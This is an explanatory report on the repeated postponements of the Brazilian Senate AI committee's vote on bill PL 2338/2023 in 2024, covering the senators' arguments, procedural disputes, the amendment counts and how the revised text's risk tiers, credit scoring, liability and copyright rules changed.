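# Why Brazil's Senate AI committee kept postponing its vote on bill PL 2338/2023, June to December 2024

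## What was the committee being asked to vote on?

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that would set general rules for developing and using artificial intelligence. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it on 3 May 2023. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses, sets requirements for others and gives rights to the people the systems affect. A temporary Senate committee, known by its Portuguese initials CTIA, planned to vote on it in mid-2024. After repeated postponements, the committee approved a revised text on 5 December, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December. The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee scheduled a new round of hearings from June to September 2025 (Comissão Especial sobre o PL 2338/2023, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025).

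### From a commission of jurists to a bill

The Chamber had already sent the Senate an AI bill, PL 21/2020, but it was mostly a statement of principles, with little on who would enforce them. In 2022 Pacheco set up a commission of jurists to help the Senate draft a fuller bill. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and its members included the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes and Bruno Bioni, founder of Data Privacy Brasil. PL 2338/2023 came out of the commission's work, with Pacheco as its formal author.

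On 15 August 2023 the Senate approved Pacheco's request for a committee to examine the jurists' proposals and any related bills. The CTIA began work the next day with 13 full members, 13 substitutes and a term of 120 days. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the bill, shows that Pacheco sent the committee PL 2338 and five other bills in August 2023, then four more in February 2024. Two of the ten were removed in June 2024 at the request of their author, Senator Chico Rodrigues. A vote for PL 2338 would shelve all the others, including the Chamber's bill.

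Senators gave figures ranging from nine to more than 140 for the number of public hearings the committee had held by 2024. The committee's own log, the Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023), lists ten between 17 October and 1 November 2023, with about 70 speaking slots in total. The larger figures probably count seminars, speakers, or the jurists' earlier sessions. All ten hearings took place before there was any replacement text to discuss.

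### The three senators in charge

Carlos Viana, a Podemos party senator from the state of Minas Gerais, chaired the committee. The chair sets the agenda and decides when to call a vote. In 2024 he was also running for mayor of Belo Horizonte, the state capital.

The vice-chair was Marcos Pontes of São Paulo, a former astronaut who had served as science minister under President Jair Bolsonaro. Pontes presided over most of the 2023 hearings, and in November of that year he filed amendment no. 1, a complete alternative to Pacheco's bill.

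The committee would vote on a substitute text written by Eduardo Gomes of Tocantins, which fully replaced Pacheco's original bill. Gomes was the rapporteur, the senator who drafts the committee's report and decides which amendments to recommend. That made his post the most important one for the content of the law.

Gomes and Pontes both belonged to the Liberal Party (also abbreviated PL), which was Bolsonaro's party and the main party of opposition to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The senator writing the bill was therefore in the same party as Marcos Rogério, whom Brasil de Fato identified in December 2024 as leader of the opposition.

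Gomes nonetheless worked closely with that government. When he presented his first draft in April 2024, he thanked several ministers and described the text as a broad collaboration between the Senate and the executive, coordinated by Alexandre Padilha, Lula's minister for relations with Congress. Padilha attended the meeting. Gomes had been government leader under Bolsonaro not long before, and deputies from other parties praised his skill at striking deals. He needed that skill because his text had to satisfy both a government he opposed and a party that distrusted regulation.

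### What the substitute text would do

Gomes presented a preliminary text on 24 April 2024. According to the transcript, the Senado Federal's *15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he stressed that it was not yet a formal report, which would have had to rule on every bill before the committee. He wanted criticism first, and the minutes, the Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), record 8 May as the deadline for suggestions. Gomes said the draft combined the Chamber's bill with Pacheco's and borrowed from the British approach, President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's regulation. The formal report followed on 7 June. Revisions in June and July changed many details but kept its basic structure.

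That frame rests on tiers of risk. Before a system goes into use, the company that develops, supplies or operates it makes a preliminary assessment of where it belongs. Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024) summarised the tiers as they stood in July:

- **Excessive risk.** The bill would prohibit these systems. Examples are autonomous weapons that attack without human intervention and cameras that identify people in public spaces. The camera ban has exceptions for missing persons, public security and criminal justice, which on their face cover a lot of police work.
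- **High risk.** The bill would allow these systems under stricter duties. Examples are self-driving vehicles, aids to medical diagnosis and AI in law enforcement.
- **Everything else.** Lighter, general rules apply. Gomes's own examples of trivial AI were spell-checkers, spam filters and most video games.

For a business, the most important question is whether its product falls in the high-risk tier. If it does, the business must keep a record of the system's operations, test its reliability, and give regulators an algorithmic impact assessment, which examines how the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

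The tiers would also need updating because, as Pontes pointed out, a use that looks dangerous today may look harmless in a few years, and vice versa. Gomes's answer was to let regulators revise the list. In December 2023, Viana had proposed removing that power, but Gomes refused because he thought new applications would appear faster than Congress could legislate.

The bill would give people affected by AI systems the right to know in advance that they were dealing with one, the right to privacy and, depending on the context, the right to human participation in a decision. When the state uses AI to make a decision with significant legal effects, citizens could demand an explanation and a human review.

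The SIA, a national system that joins Brazil's existing regulators under a coordinating authority, would enforce the law. Gomes argued that nobody was better placed than the Central Bank to oversee AI in finance, and he said the same of Anvisa, the health regulator, in medicine and Anatel in telecommunications. The system needs a coordinator because AI is also used in sectors that have no regulator, and separate agencies can act inconsistently. The April text let the government choose the coordinator. Gomes said he was favorable to the government's request for the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, provided that it was restructured and strengthened. By June the text named the ANPD.

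The bill also covered copyright and labor. Gomes thought earlier proposals had treated copyright too timidly. The July version allowed developers to use protected works to build AI systems if they had obtained the works lawfully and had no commercial purpose, among other conditions. On labor, a council within the SIA would draw up guidelines to limit the harm that AI could do to workers.

The April draft also contained a chapter on generative AI, which produces text, images or video. Gomes, the rapporteur, presented the chapter as a defence against fake news, hate and violence, and as a way to preserve "information integrity", the bill's term for a reliable and plural information environment. Two months later Viana insisted that the report avoided the subject of fake news, but people worried about limits on speech could fairly cite Gomes's introduction as evidence that it did not.

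### The steps of a vote

A bill before the CTIA had to pass through the following steps, most of which senators went over aloud on 18 June, when Gomes read his report:

1. The rapporteur reads the report, which recommends a text and rules on each amendment so far.
2. Members may ask for time to study it. The chair grants a collective review, a pause for everyone at once, which can happen only once and lasts at most five days.
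3. The reading also opens a new period for amendments. The rapporteur answers them in a supplementary opinion, which can revise the substitute text.
4. The committee votes.
5. The full Senate votes.
6. The Chamber of Deputies reviews the bill. If deputies change it, it returns to the Senate.

Collective review could delay the bill only briefly, but amendments could delay it for longer because each batch gave the rapporteur more to answer and could produce a changed text that members then wanted to read. Viana said in June that he hoped the new amendment period would be the last, but senators were still filing amendments on 3 December, two days before the committee voted.

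The CTIA's vote mattered more because no other committee would consider the bill before it reached the full Senate. Broad bills often go through several standing committees, and a senator who loses in one can try again in the next. On 18 June, Alessandro Vieira, a senator who wanted the CTIA to move ahead, asked which committees would come next, since colleagues could take their remaining concerns there. Viana replied that a report approved by the CTIA would go straight to the full Senate, according to the meeting's transcript, the Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

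Senators drew opposite conclusions from this. Pontes wanted the committee to take more time, because a mistake could go directly to the floor. Fabiano Contarato, of Lula's Workers' Party, answered that the committee could safely send the bill on, because the full Senate and then the Chamber would both debate it. Pontes was closer to right about the Senate. When the bill reached the floor in December, senators filed 45 amendments, and Gomes, still the rapporteur, recommended none of them.

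Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, warned that a much weaker bill might prevail if this one stalled. He did not name it, but he most likely meant the Chamber's PL 21/2020.

### The 2024 calendar

In April, Gomes had spoken of a finished result by the end of the year, when Brazil would host the G20 summit. By June, Viana wanted the committee to vote sooner, before Congress's winter recess began on 18 July. One reason he gave was that the committee was due to expire.

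A temporary committee has a fixed term, and any extension needs the full Senate's approval. The CTIA had already received extensions of 120 days in December 2023 and 55 days in May 2024. On 18 June, Viana told members that the committee's term would end in August. It may have ended sooner, as the later renewals are consistent with a term ending around 17 July, the last day before the recess.

The Senate renewed the committee's term that same day, after two competing requests. Viana had asked on 9 July for 156 more days (Senado Federal, *Requerimento n° 513, de 2024*, 2024), which would have carried the committee to about 20 December. On 17 July the Senate instead approved Pacheco's request for 60 days (Senado Federal, *Requerimento n° 534, de 2024*, 2024), and Viana's lapsed. The new term ran only to mid-September, so the committee would need another extension unless it voted first. Pontes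 obtained 60 more days on 11 September and a further extension on 13 November.

Because of the municipal elections in October, a vote delayed past the recess would probably be delayed by months rather than weeks. Senators were not up for election, except those running for mayor, such as Viana, but they had allies to support at home and would spend much of August and September away from Brasília. The committee had 30 days between the reading of the report on 18 June and the start of the recess, and at that same June meeting it agreed to hold five more public hearings.

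## Why was the vote put off in June and July?

The committee missed three dates in four weeks. It cancelled a meeting on 12 June and postponed a vote from 4 July to 9 July. On 9 July Viana, the chair, refused to hold the vote and set no new date. Opposition senators and business groups had wanted more time throughout, but Viana made the last decision himself, after spending June arguing against delay. By then he was probably most worried that such a contested text would fail later, in the full Senate or the Chamber.

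### A cancelled meeting

Gomes filed his report on Friday 7 June, and the committee scheduled a meeting for 2 p.m. on Wednesday 12 June. The agenda, the Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA, em 12 de junho de 2024* (2024), includes a correction made at 09:55 that morning marking the meeting as cancelled, but gives no reason. The most likely reason is a rush of amendments. The agenda listed six, but according to the Senado Federal's log of the bill, senators filed 21 more on 11 June and another eight on 12 June.

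On 18 June Viana complained that the committee had been trying to deliver the report for "at least three times, three weeks". The log shows only one failed attempt, the cancelled meeting, which was the only meeting on the calendar between Gomes's April presentation and 18 June. Viana may have been counting calendar weeks: Gomes filed the report in the first, the committee cancelled its meeting in the second, and Gomes read the report in the third. He could also have meant private efforts to settle a text before 7 June, which would not appear in the log.

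### The argument on 18 June

Gomes read out a new version of the report. He said late negotiations had left him presenting a text he did not fully agree with, and compared the process to a 400-metre hurdles race with all the hurdles in the last ten metres. He also apologised in advance for formal errors.

A collective review and five more public hearings then slowed the bill down. Viana granted the review after Fabiano Contarato and Weverton, a senator from the centre-left PDT, asked for time to study the report. Contarato and Weverton wanted the bill to advance, so this pause was hardly an opposition tactic. The committee approved the hearings at Pontes's request, as the Senado Federal's *Resultado da 16ª Reunião da CTIA, em 18 de junho de 2024* (2024) confirms.

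Pontes had a good argument for the hearings. Gomes's text differed so much from the one examined in 2023 that even people who had already testified were unsure of their position on it. He thought the committee could hold all five hearings and still vote by 17 July, according to the Senado Federal's transcript.

Pontes also saw no reason for Brazil to be among the first countries to regulate. He argued that Brazil could wait, then copy what worked abroad and avoid what failed. He compared this to driving at night in fog, when he used to let a bus overtake him and then follow it because the driver knew the road. As an example from abroad, he claimed that Europe had had to withdraw its AI law after heavy criticism, but the European Union had just adopted it.

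Laércio Oliveira, a senator from the right-wing party Progressistas, wanted the hearings held before the report was read. He argued that the AI bill was still very new compared with another bill he was about to take on as rapporteur, which had been in Congress for 12 years. He had filed nearly 30 amendments to the AI bill and said they were meant to help Gomes, since amendments were the formal way to pass on ideas he had received from outsiders who knew the subject.

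Viana was suspicious. Some of those who had taken part in the earlier hearings had already submitted 40 amendments, he said, so why were they back with 40 or 50 more? He warned against using requests as a way to "postpone, postpone, postpone" until the second half of the year. Gomes found it odd, too, that people who had had every chance to contribute were now asking for extensions. (Viana filed two amendments of his own that day.)

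The government's allies wanted a vote before the recess. Jaques Wagner said the perfect was the enemy of the good, and pointed out that the electoral court had already written its own AI rules for the coming elections because Congress had not passed a law. Contarato cited a year of debate, ten hearings, more than 80 guests and two extensions. He said senators would never move forward if they waited for a text that covered every nuance.

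Contarato's numbers were not really relevant to Pontes's complaint about which text the witnesses had seen. Pontes was right on that narrow point, and the committee held the hearings he wanted. But Viana also had a point that new hearings would lead to new requests, and nobody had proposed a rule for when to stop.

### Three hearings instead of five

On 1 July Pontes opened the first of the new hearings by announcing that there would be only three. He said that Viana had asked him to drop two to speed up the process, and that a vote was possible that same week. He added that colleagues had criticised him for wanting to prolong the discussion (Senado Federal, *17ª Reunião*, 2024).

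The committee heard 27 speakers in three afternoons:

- **1 July:** risk classification, with seven speakers, mostly from business and technology groups.
- **2 July:** a more mixed panel of nine, including academics, a trade union lawyer, the telecoms industry and Reporters Without Borders.
- **3 July:** governance of AI systems, with eleven speakers. They included Google, the banking federation and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat.

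The witnesses disagreed about timing as much as the senators did. Felipe França of Conselho Digital, a technology industry group, compared regulating AI now to regulating the internet in 1980 and said the text was not ready. Paula Guedes spoke the next day for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. She said regulation was urgent because AI was already causing harm and voluntary codes were no longer enough to prevent it (Senado Federal, *18ª Reunião*, 2024). Her coalition supported the 18 June text, with some criticisms.

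Some evidence suggests that the hearings improved the bill. On 2 July Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, questioned a ten-year obligation on developers in article 32. He said AI systems can change daily and asked which version the obligation would cover. Two days later Gomes set a five-year period in that article for keeping technical documents. The timing is consistent with Meira's objection having led to the change, though others may have asked for it too.

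Senators gave inconsistent totals for the hearings held so far. Gomes said on 4 July that the three new hearings brought the total to 12. In a speech on 9 July, he put the total at 12 and then at 14. Viana also said 12 that day, and claimed that the committee had held all five hearings Pontes had requested.

The committee held ten hearings in 2023 and three in July 2024, for a total of 13. The figure of 12 probably comes from adding the July hearings to the nine earlier ones that Viana counted in June. His claim about the five hearings is wrong, because the committee had held only three, apparently after Viana asked to cut the number. It did not hold a fourth until September.

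### The new text of 4 July

At the end of the 2 July hearing, Viana was still planning a vote for Thursday 4 July. Gomes used Thursday's meeting to read his supplementary opinion, and Viana postponed the vote again, to 10 a.m. on Tuesday 9 July.

On 1 July, Pontes had asked to see the next version of the text early, because he disliked first seeing a new version in the committee room, as had happened on 18 June. Viana said he had agreed on the Tuesday date with Pontes and other senators. The committee could hardly have studied the text any sooner, since senators had filed 26 amendments on 3 July alone.

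The totals below include three amendments that their authors later withdrew.

| Date | Amendments so far |
| --- | --- |
| 12 June, on the agenda | 6 |
| 12 June, end of day | 35 |
| 18 June, at the meeting | 56 |
| 18 June, end of day | 99 |
| 4 July | 129 |
| 9 July | 141 |
| 11 July | 145 |

Senators filed 53 amendments on 18 June, the most in a single day, so counts from that date vary a lot depending on the hour they were taken.

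Gomes also began accepting a smaller share of amendments. In June he had accepted 29 of the first 55, at least in part. Of the next 74, he accepted five in full and seven in part, perhaps because the easier ones had come first. This gave many senators a reason to want another round. Marcos Rogério, for example, had filed 11 of the 74, and Gomes accepted one.

Gomes sent mixed signals about delaying the bill. The Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião* (2024) records him saying that the committee would discuss it further if needed. In the same speech, he said the committee should at least move ahead on the points it had already agreed on, because anything else was stalling or a boycott.

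Esperidião Amin, an experienced senator, was not on the committee, but senators like him would decide whether the bill passed on the floor. He came to the meeting concerned that the bill extended into areas that other laws covered. Gomes's speech reassured him, but he compared himself to Saint Thomas, who believed only what he saw, and said he would wait for the final text.

Viana also said on 4 July that he hoped to meet a request from Pacheco for a vote in the week of 15 July. Pacheco probably meant a vote of the full Senate, since the committee was due to finish on 9 July. On 9 July, Gomes said that Pacheco had never called him, Viana or Pontes to ask them to hurry. The two accounts conflict unless Gomes did not count a request for a vote by a certain date as asking them to hurry.

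### Did Viana grant a second review?

The meeting of 9 July began with a point of order from Marcos Rogério, a formal challenge to the way the chair had applied the rules. Rogério said that Viana had granted a collective review of the revised text at the end of the 4 July meeting, and that he had lacked the power to do so. The argument went as follows:

1. A Senate committee can take decisions only when a majority of its members is present.
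2. Granting a review is part of deciding on a bill, so it needs the same majority.
3. The attendance list on 4 July showed six members at that moment, one short of a majority.
4. The review was therefore void, and Viana would have to wait for a meeting with a quorum to grant one.

Rogério accepted that a chair could allow a second review when a report had changed substantially. The objection was only to the missing quorum. But a new five-day review starting on 9 July would have left only 15 to 17 July for a vote before the recess.

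Viana rejected the point of order. He said he had granted the review at the 18th meeting and had only made a comment at the 20th, on 4 July. When Rogério pressed him, he said that on that day he had granted only more time before the vote, not a review. The Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião* (2024) records the exchange.

The transcript of 4 July contradicts him. At the end of the meeting, Viana says he is granting collective review, as agreed with all the members, and calls the vote for the following Tuesday. He also placed the first review at the 18th meeting, which was the hearing of 2 July. He had granted it at the 16th, on 18 June. He may have confused the meeting's number with the date.

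The transcript clearly contradicts Viana, and it is a fuller record than the log or the minutes. Viana's position still has some support. The log's entry for 4 July covers only the reading of Gomes's opinion, and Rogério noted that the minutes did not include a review either.

Viana's denial that he had granted a second review was convenient for him because it left nothing to annul. Rogério said this amounted to accepting the request in reverse and did not pursue the matter. The denial also meant that no review prevented a vote that morning.

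### Why Viana refused to hold the vote

Viana had told Gomes earlier in the day that a vote was not possible. He now told the committee that the decision was his, as chair, and that there would be no vote until they had clarified the text point by point. The Senado Federal's *Resultado da 21ª Reunião da CTIA, em 9 de julho de 2024* (2024) lists the official outcome as *Adiado* (postponed).

That same day, Rogério filed Request 10, to postpone the discussion of the bill, and Request 11, to postpone the vote. Viana's decision gave him the delay he wanted without the committee having to vote on either request. Both stayed pending until 28 November, when the chair declared them moot.

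The official reason for the delay was that some points were unresolved, but Viana said the committee had already dealt with most of the disputed matters. If 1% or 2% of the text was in doubt, he said, they should take it out and not endanger the other 98%. Taken literally, this meant deleting a few passages and voting rather than postponing indefinitely.

Online criticism made him angrier. He accused some people in Congress of making money on social media by raising false alarms about censorship, and said the Senate was not a circus ring. Rogério objected to the phrase. Viana thought the critics were attacking things the bill did not contain, so their campaign mattered mainly for its effect on other senators' votes.

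**The risk of defeat** is the most convincing explanation. Viana said that a very controversial bill would not get the votes it needed in the full Senate or in the Chamber. Gomes thought that even passing it in the Senate might be useless, because the text could reach the Chamber around the recess and deputies could shelve it. He said they had done this with about ten Senate bills, including one on video-on-demand services that senators had passed unanimously. These concerns would explain why the chair gave up the July vote he had insisted on, even if he could have won it in committee.

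Gomes raised the question of what would happen if the committee voted that day, but did not answer it. He said that the opposition had once had the chance to rush the text through, and that the government had had the same chance soon afterwards, when members could take part remotely. There is no recorded vote to check this against, but it is plausible for a small committee with thin attendance, where the majority could depend on who turned up. Gomes said that nobody was "in a hurry to get it wrong", and his point was that neither side should want to win that way.

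No one gave the elections as a reason for the postponement. Gomes mentioned Viana's plan to run for mayor only to explain why Pontes had chaired most of the hearings. Izalci Lucas, a Liberal Party senator, suspected that the Supreme Court and the electoral court wanted the bill quickly for reasons of their own, which would make the elections a reason to hurry. Viana must have known that not voting before the recess would mean a long wait, which may have suited him as a candidate. But nothing he or his colleagues said on 9 July shows that he postponed the vote for that reason.

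Izalci had come to ask for a delay until after the recess, and he congratulated Viana. He said he was worried about start-ups and innovation, and cited objections from the industry confederation CNI. He asked why Brazil was in such a rush when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had spent five years discussing the subject. Viana replied that every sector had been heard. "But they weren't satisfied", Izalci answered. Much of the argument over timing was about when consultation should end. Viana considered it finished once everyone had spoken, while Izalci wanted it to continue until the text changed.

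Viana and Izalci agreed that the law would soon need revision. Viana expected this within two years, and Izalci said next week. Each used that to support the position he already held. Congress could pass an imperfect law and repair it later, or it could leave out the details that would soon be outdated. Passing an imperfect law would be quicker, but it relied on Congress returning to the subject promptly, and Pontes had warned more than once that Congress would be too slow.

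Rogério Carvalho, a senator from Lula's Workers' Party, accepted that the text needed adjustments but wanted the committee to finish, so that Brazil would not fall behind again. Pontes now took a middle position, welcoming more discussion because most senators did not know the subject but warning against an "infinite loop". Viana closed the meeting by promising that the committee would not give up on voting.

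Two days later, Senator Mecias de Jesus of the Republicanos party filed four more amendments. The bill's log then has no entries until 2 September.

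## What did the June and July revisions change, and whose demands did they meet?

Business groups gained more than anyone else from the July revision. Gomes narrowed the high-risk tier again, gave trade secrets more protection, recognised international certification and took credit scoring off the high-risk list. But he would not change the bill's broad scope or its rules on liability for harm, public scrutiny of impact assessments and payment for copyrighted works. Consumer groups lost on credit scoring and never got the liability rule they wanted. Creators kept most of what they had, and workers gained a little.

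### From the June text to the July text

Much of the shift in favour of business had already happened by 18 June. Gomes said that day, according to the Senado Federal transcript, that he had revised almost all the examples of high-risk AI so that the stricter rules would not cover whole sectors. On 4 July he gave the same reason, in nearly the same words, for revising the risk articles again.

These were the main differences between the two versions:

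| Subject | 18 June | 4 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses | A list, already narrowed | Classification must also weigh the probability and severity of harm |
| Criteria for adding uses to the list | Any material or moral damage could count | Only significant damage counts |
| Credit scoring | "Must remain" high-risk, according to the report | Off the list |
| Trade secrets | Not among the law's founding principles | Added to them |
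| Certification | Seals and certifying bodies | Internationally recognised standards also count as good practice |
| Technical documents for general-purpose models | Ten years | Five years, available to the ANPD |
| Copyright sandbox | The SIA may set one up | The SIA and the relevant sector regulator must set one up |

The wording on probability and severity probably matters most to companies. For example, the July list covered software that helps doctors diagnose patients, but only where there was a significant risk to people's physical and mental integrity, according to the text quoted in the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers' opinion of 25 July (IAB's *Parecer*). A developer could accept that its product was of a listed type and still argue that the harm was too unlikely or too small to count. Companies also make the first risk assessment themselves, so they would be the first to judge whether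 the risk was significant.

The IAB disliked the medical entry for a different reason. It thought a separate high-risk label would conflict with the four risk levels that Anvisa, the health regulator, already uses for medical devices.

The protection of trade secrets extended beyond the bill's opening principles. According to the Senado Federal's transcript of 4 July, Gomes also tied companies' governance duties to the state of the art and to "reasonable efforts" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. He said the publication of impact assessments would also have to be weighed against those secrets. A company that wanted to withhold part of an assessment would therefore have had a stronger case in July than in June.

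Some revisions changed when parts of the law would take effect. The chapter on supervision would apply as soon as the law was published, but the penalties would come later, to give companies time to adapt. Incentives for start-ups and small firms would apply immediately.

### Whose amendments did Gomes accept?

By 4 July Gomes had ruled on 129 amendments, less three that their authors had withdrawn:

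| Amendments | Accepted in full | Accepted in part | Rejected | Withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nos. 1–55 | 16 | 13 | 24 | 2 |
| Nos. 56–129 | 5 | 7 | 61 | 1 |

The second row follows the official outcome, Senado Federal's *Resultado da 20ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), because Gomes made mistakes when he read his opinion aloud. He accepted amendment no. 96 but then left it out of his closing list, and he listed no. 126 as both rejected and partly accepted.

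All 12 successful amendments in the second batch came from five senators. Izalci Lucas had four, Laércio Oliveira and Vanderlan Cardoso three each, and Carlos Portinho and Marcos Rogério one each. Izalci, Portinho and Rogério belonged to the opposition Liberal Party, so the opposition got some of the changes it wanted. Five of the 12 dealt with standards and certification, four with the risk criteria and two with trade secrets. The remaining amendment let companies use processes as well as tools to keep automatic records of a high-risk system.

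Pontes filed 13 of these amendments, second only to Laércio Oliveira's 20, and Gomes accepted none of the 13. In June, Gomes had accepted more of Pontes's amendment no. 1, a complete alternative to the bill. An earlier version of the June report, Gomes's *Parecer* (2024), included only the amendment's principles. By 18 June, Gomes had also adopted most of its definitions, its proposal for a chapter on promoting innovation, and something close to its advisory bodies.

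Gomes rejected the other amendments for reasons that varied by subject:

- **Scope, principles and definitions.** He wanted to keep these broad enough to protect people's rights.
- **Rules for particular sectors.** He thought that naming an economic sector would defeat the purpose of a general law, since the sector regulators could write those rules.
- **Impact assessments.** Senators had proposed changes to public participation, publication and the use of outside consultants. Gomes answered that regulation based on risk needs some public scrutiny to be compatible with rights.
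- **Liability.** He preferred to leave the general rules alone while Congress was reforming the Civil Code and the Supreme Court was considering related questions.
- **Copyright.** He turned down all eight amendments, citing the need to protect the creative industries.

The June revisions had met competing demands more evenly. Gomes accepted an amendment that extended the bill's prohibitions from using banned systems to developing them as well. Another made public participation the rule in impact assessments, where the text had said "whenever possible". But he also exempted distributors from preparing those assessments and limited outside audits to systems that were high-risk or had significant legal effects. He refused to confine the whole law to high-risk systems or to delete the high-risk list.

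None of these rejections was final. According to the Senado Federal's record of the December opinion, Gomes then took up at least eight of the amendments rejected in July.

### How credit scoring left the high-risk list

Lenders use AI to estimate whether someone can repay a loan, and a bad score can keep that person from buying a home or starting a business. Pacheco's original bill classed these systems as high-risk. In amendment no. 3, Viana proposed removing them from the high-risk list and limiting the list's entry on biometric identification.

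The April draft had probably already left out credit scoring. In May, Idec (2024), a consumer protection institute, called this omission a gap and asked Gomes to treat credit scoring as high-risk.

On 18 June Gomes accepted part of Viana's amendment. He agreed to reduce the biometric systems on the list, but said that credit assessment "undeniably" had significant consequences for the people affected and must remain high-risk.

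The June report had rejected the part of amendment no. 3 that removed credit assessment, and had given a reason. The July opinion described the removal as a result of partly accepting the amendment. It said the June text had failed to reflect that acceptance. Gomes presented the change among his corrections and adjustments to the drafting.

Gomes's staff may have carried over the June passage on credit scoring by mistake after negotiators had agreed to drop the provision, since it is almost identical to the one in the earlier version of the report. Gomes had warned the committee on 18 June that the report would contain formal errors. That day he also rejected amendment no. 48, which concerned the inclusion of credit assessment systems. The rejection would fit a decision to leave them out.

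Still, calling the change a correction was misleading. If the June passage was out of date, Gomes should have withdrawn or answered its argument in the July opinion, but he did neither. Senators who heard only the July reading could easily have missed that the change removed a substantive protection.

Using AI to score borrowers would no longer automatically subject a bank or lender to the high-risk duties. Regulators could restore those duties, since article 15 allowed the SIA to identify new high-risk uses. Idec's demand would be met only if a regulator, most likely the Central Bank, decided to act.

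### What did industry still want?

On 9 July Izalci brought the committee a report from the CNI. He said that Brasscom, an association of technology companies, and other groups shared its concerns, according to Senado Federal's transcript. ABES, which represents software companies, had a speaker at a Senate debate on 11 June. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) list Data Privacy Brasil and the association for reprographic rights among the other participants, so groups outside industry had access too.

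Izalci's main legal objection was to article 1. He argued that it regulated the technology itself and not its uses, unlike the approach in Britain, Japan, the United States, Singapore and Europe.

Izalci was partly right. Article 1 covered the design and development of AI systems as well as their use, but a system's purpose and context determined whether it was high-risk, so a company's heaviest duties did depend on use. The earlier June version also exempted research and testing on systems that were not on the market. Europe was a poor example for him to choose, because the EU's law also covers companies that put general-purpose models on the market, whatever their customers do with them.

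Pontes criticized the risk lists. He suggested asking whether each provision would still be true in ten years, and thought a list of high-risk uses written into the law would soon be out of date. He also complained that the classification was too subjective and would create legal uncertainty.

These two complaints are hard to satisfy together. A general standard stays current longer than a fixed list but is less predictable, because someone has to interpret it. Gomes had combined a list with criteria for updating it, and the July wording on probability and severity added more room for judgment. That helped with Pontes's first complaint and probably made the second worse.

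Izalci worried most about start-ups. He feared that young Brazilian developers would move their work abroad, since the internet let them do the same things from there. The bill promised lighter treatment for small companies, and the July text brought their incentives forward, but Izalci still thought the bill would inhibit innovation. Neither he nor Gomes estimated the costs, so the committee had little basis for deciding who was right.

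Viana replied that an unnamed confederation had presented ten points and that the committee had met nine of them. Gomes repeated the complaint later in the meeting, saying it was unacceptable to negotiate over ten points, satisfy nine and then face a public statement attacking all the committee's work because of the tenth.

They almost certainly meant the CNI, since Viana was answering Izalci, who had just cited it. On 4 July Gomes had also singled out the CNI's argument about industrial development and agreed that Brazil needed a policy to keep its factories from becoming assemblers of foreign parts.

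Neither man listed the ten points or identified the missing one, so the claim rests on their word. It could be true if most of the points were requests like the ones on certification and trade secrets. It is harder to believe if the CNI's list also covered the law's scope, liability and copyright, where Gomes had rejected every amendment in the second batch. The count also doesn't measure how important each point was. If the tenth was Izalci's objection to article 1, the CNI had lost on what the law should regulate, and nine smaller concessions might not make up for that.

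### What did consumer groups, creators and workers get?

Idec wanted strict liability, under which a person harmed by an AI system would not have to prove anyone was at fault. It also wanted the companies behind a system to be jointly liable, because victims usually know far less about the system than those companies do. Gomes kept the ordinary rules of the Civil Code and consumer law, arguing that AI was already part of everyday life and that those laws had proved adequate.

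He did make it easier to bring a case by accepting two amendments on the burden of proof in June. Article 36 of the July text required judges to reverse that burden when the victim was at a disadvantage, or when the way the system worked made proof excessively difficult. A company would then have to defend its conduct, but could still escape liability if it succeeded.

The IAB thought this was too weak. It argued that algorithms remain a "black box" even after an impact assessment, and that whoever profits from an AI system should pay for the damage it causes. It proposed strict liability for every business in the chain, whatever the level of risk, together with compulsory insurance. This would protect victims better, but it would also apply the same liability rule to a spell-checker and a self-driving lorry, which is hard to reconcile with a law based on tiers of risk.

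The groups asking for more protection also got little on **surveillance**. In May Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) criticised the April draft in a joint letter with a campaign against facial recognition and several criminal justice groups. Idec objected that the exceptions in article 14 were so broad that they would encourage excessive surveillance. But in June Gomes reduced the number of biometric systems classed as high-risk, reasoning that widespread use had shown they did not usually cause significant harm.

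One amendment that month would have required a review of a facial recognition match before anyone approached the person identified. Gomes accepted it only in part, by adding a reference to Brazil's data protection law, which is a much vaguer safeguard for someone misidentified as a suspect. The coalition still supported the 18 June text two days before Gomes read out the July concessions, so its support cannot be taken as approval of them.

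Creators had more success with the July text, which would require AI developers to disclose which protected works they had used in training and pay the owners. Owners could also forbid the use of their works, except for research and similar purposes. A technology company that retaliated, for instance by treating an artist worse on another of its services, would commit an offence under competition law.

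Pontes thought the AI bill should deal with the data that AI systems use and leave AI's effects on copyright to the 1998 copyright law. That would be tidier, but creators would have to wait for a second reform. Gomes said on 4 July that while Congress debated copyright, the protection creators actually had was "none".

The IAB supported the duties to disclose and pay, but it had two objections to the copyright section:

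1. **Owners would have to opt out.** Copyright law normally requires permission before someone uses a work. Under the bill, use would be lawful until the owner objected. The IAB wanted objections to apply retroactively, since a model may already have trained on the work.
2. **The July text added a broad exception.** It let public and private bodies mine data with AI to combat copyright infringement. The IAB warned that YouTube could use its Content ID system, which finds unauthorised copies, as a reason to extract data from any work and then reuse that data commercially.

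The second objection is strong if the IAB read the provision correctly. Gomes presented the exception as a way to protect creators, but the IAB found no limit on what a company could do with the data afterwards and recommended deleting the paragraph.

The copyright sandbox was a compromise that would let regulators and companies test rules under supervision before applying them widely. Gomes said it would cover both transparency and payment, although the passage of article 65 that the IAB quoted mentions only transparency. The preceding article contained the duty to pay, so creators would have a right to payment before anyone had settled how to calculate it.

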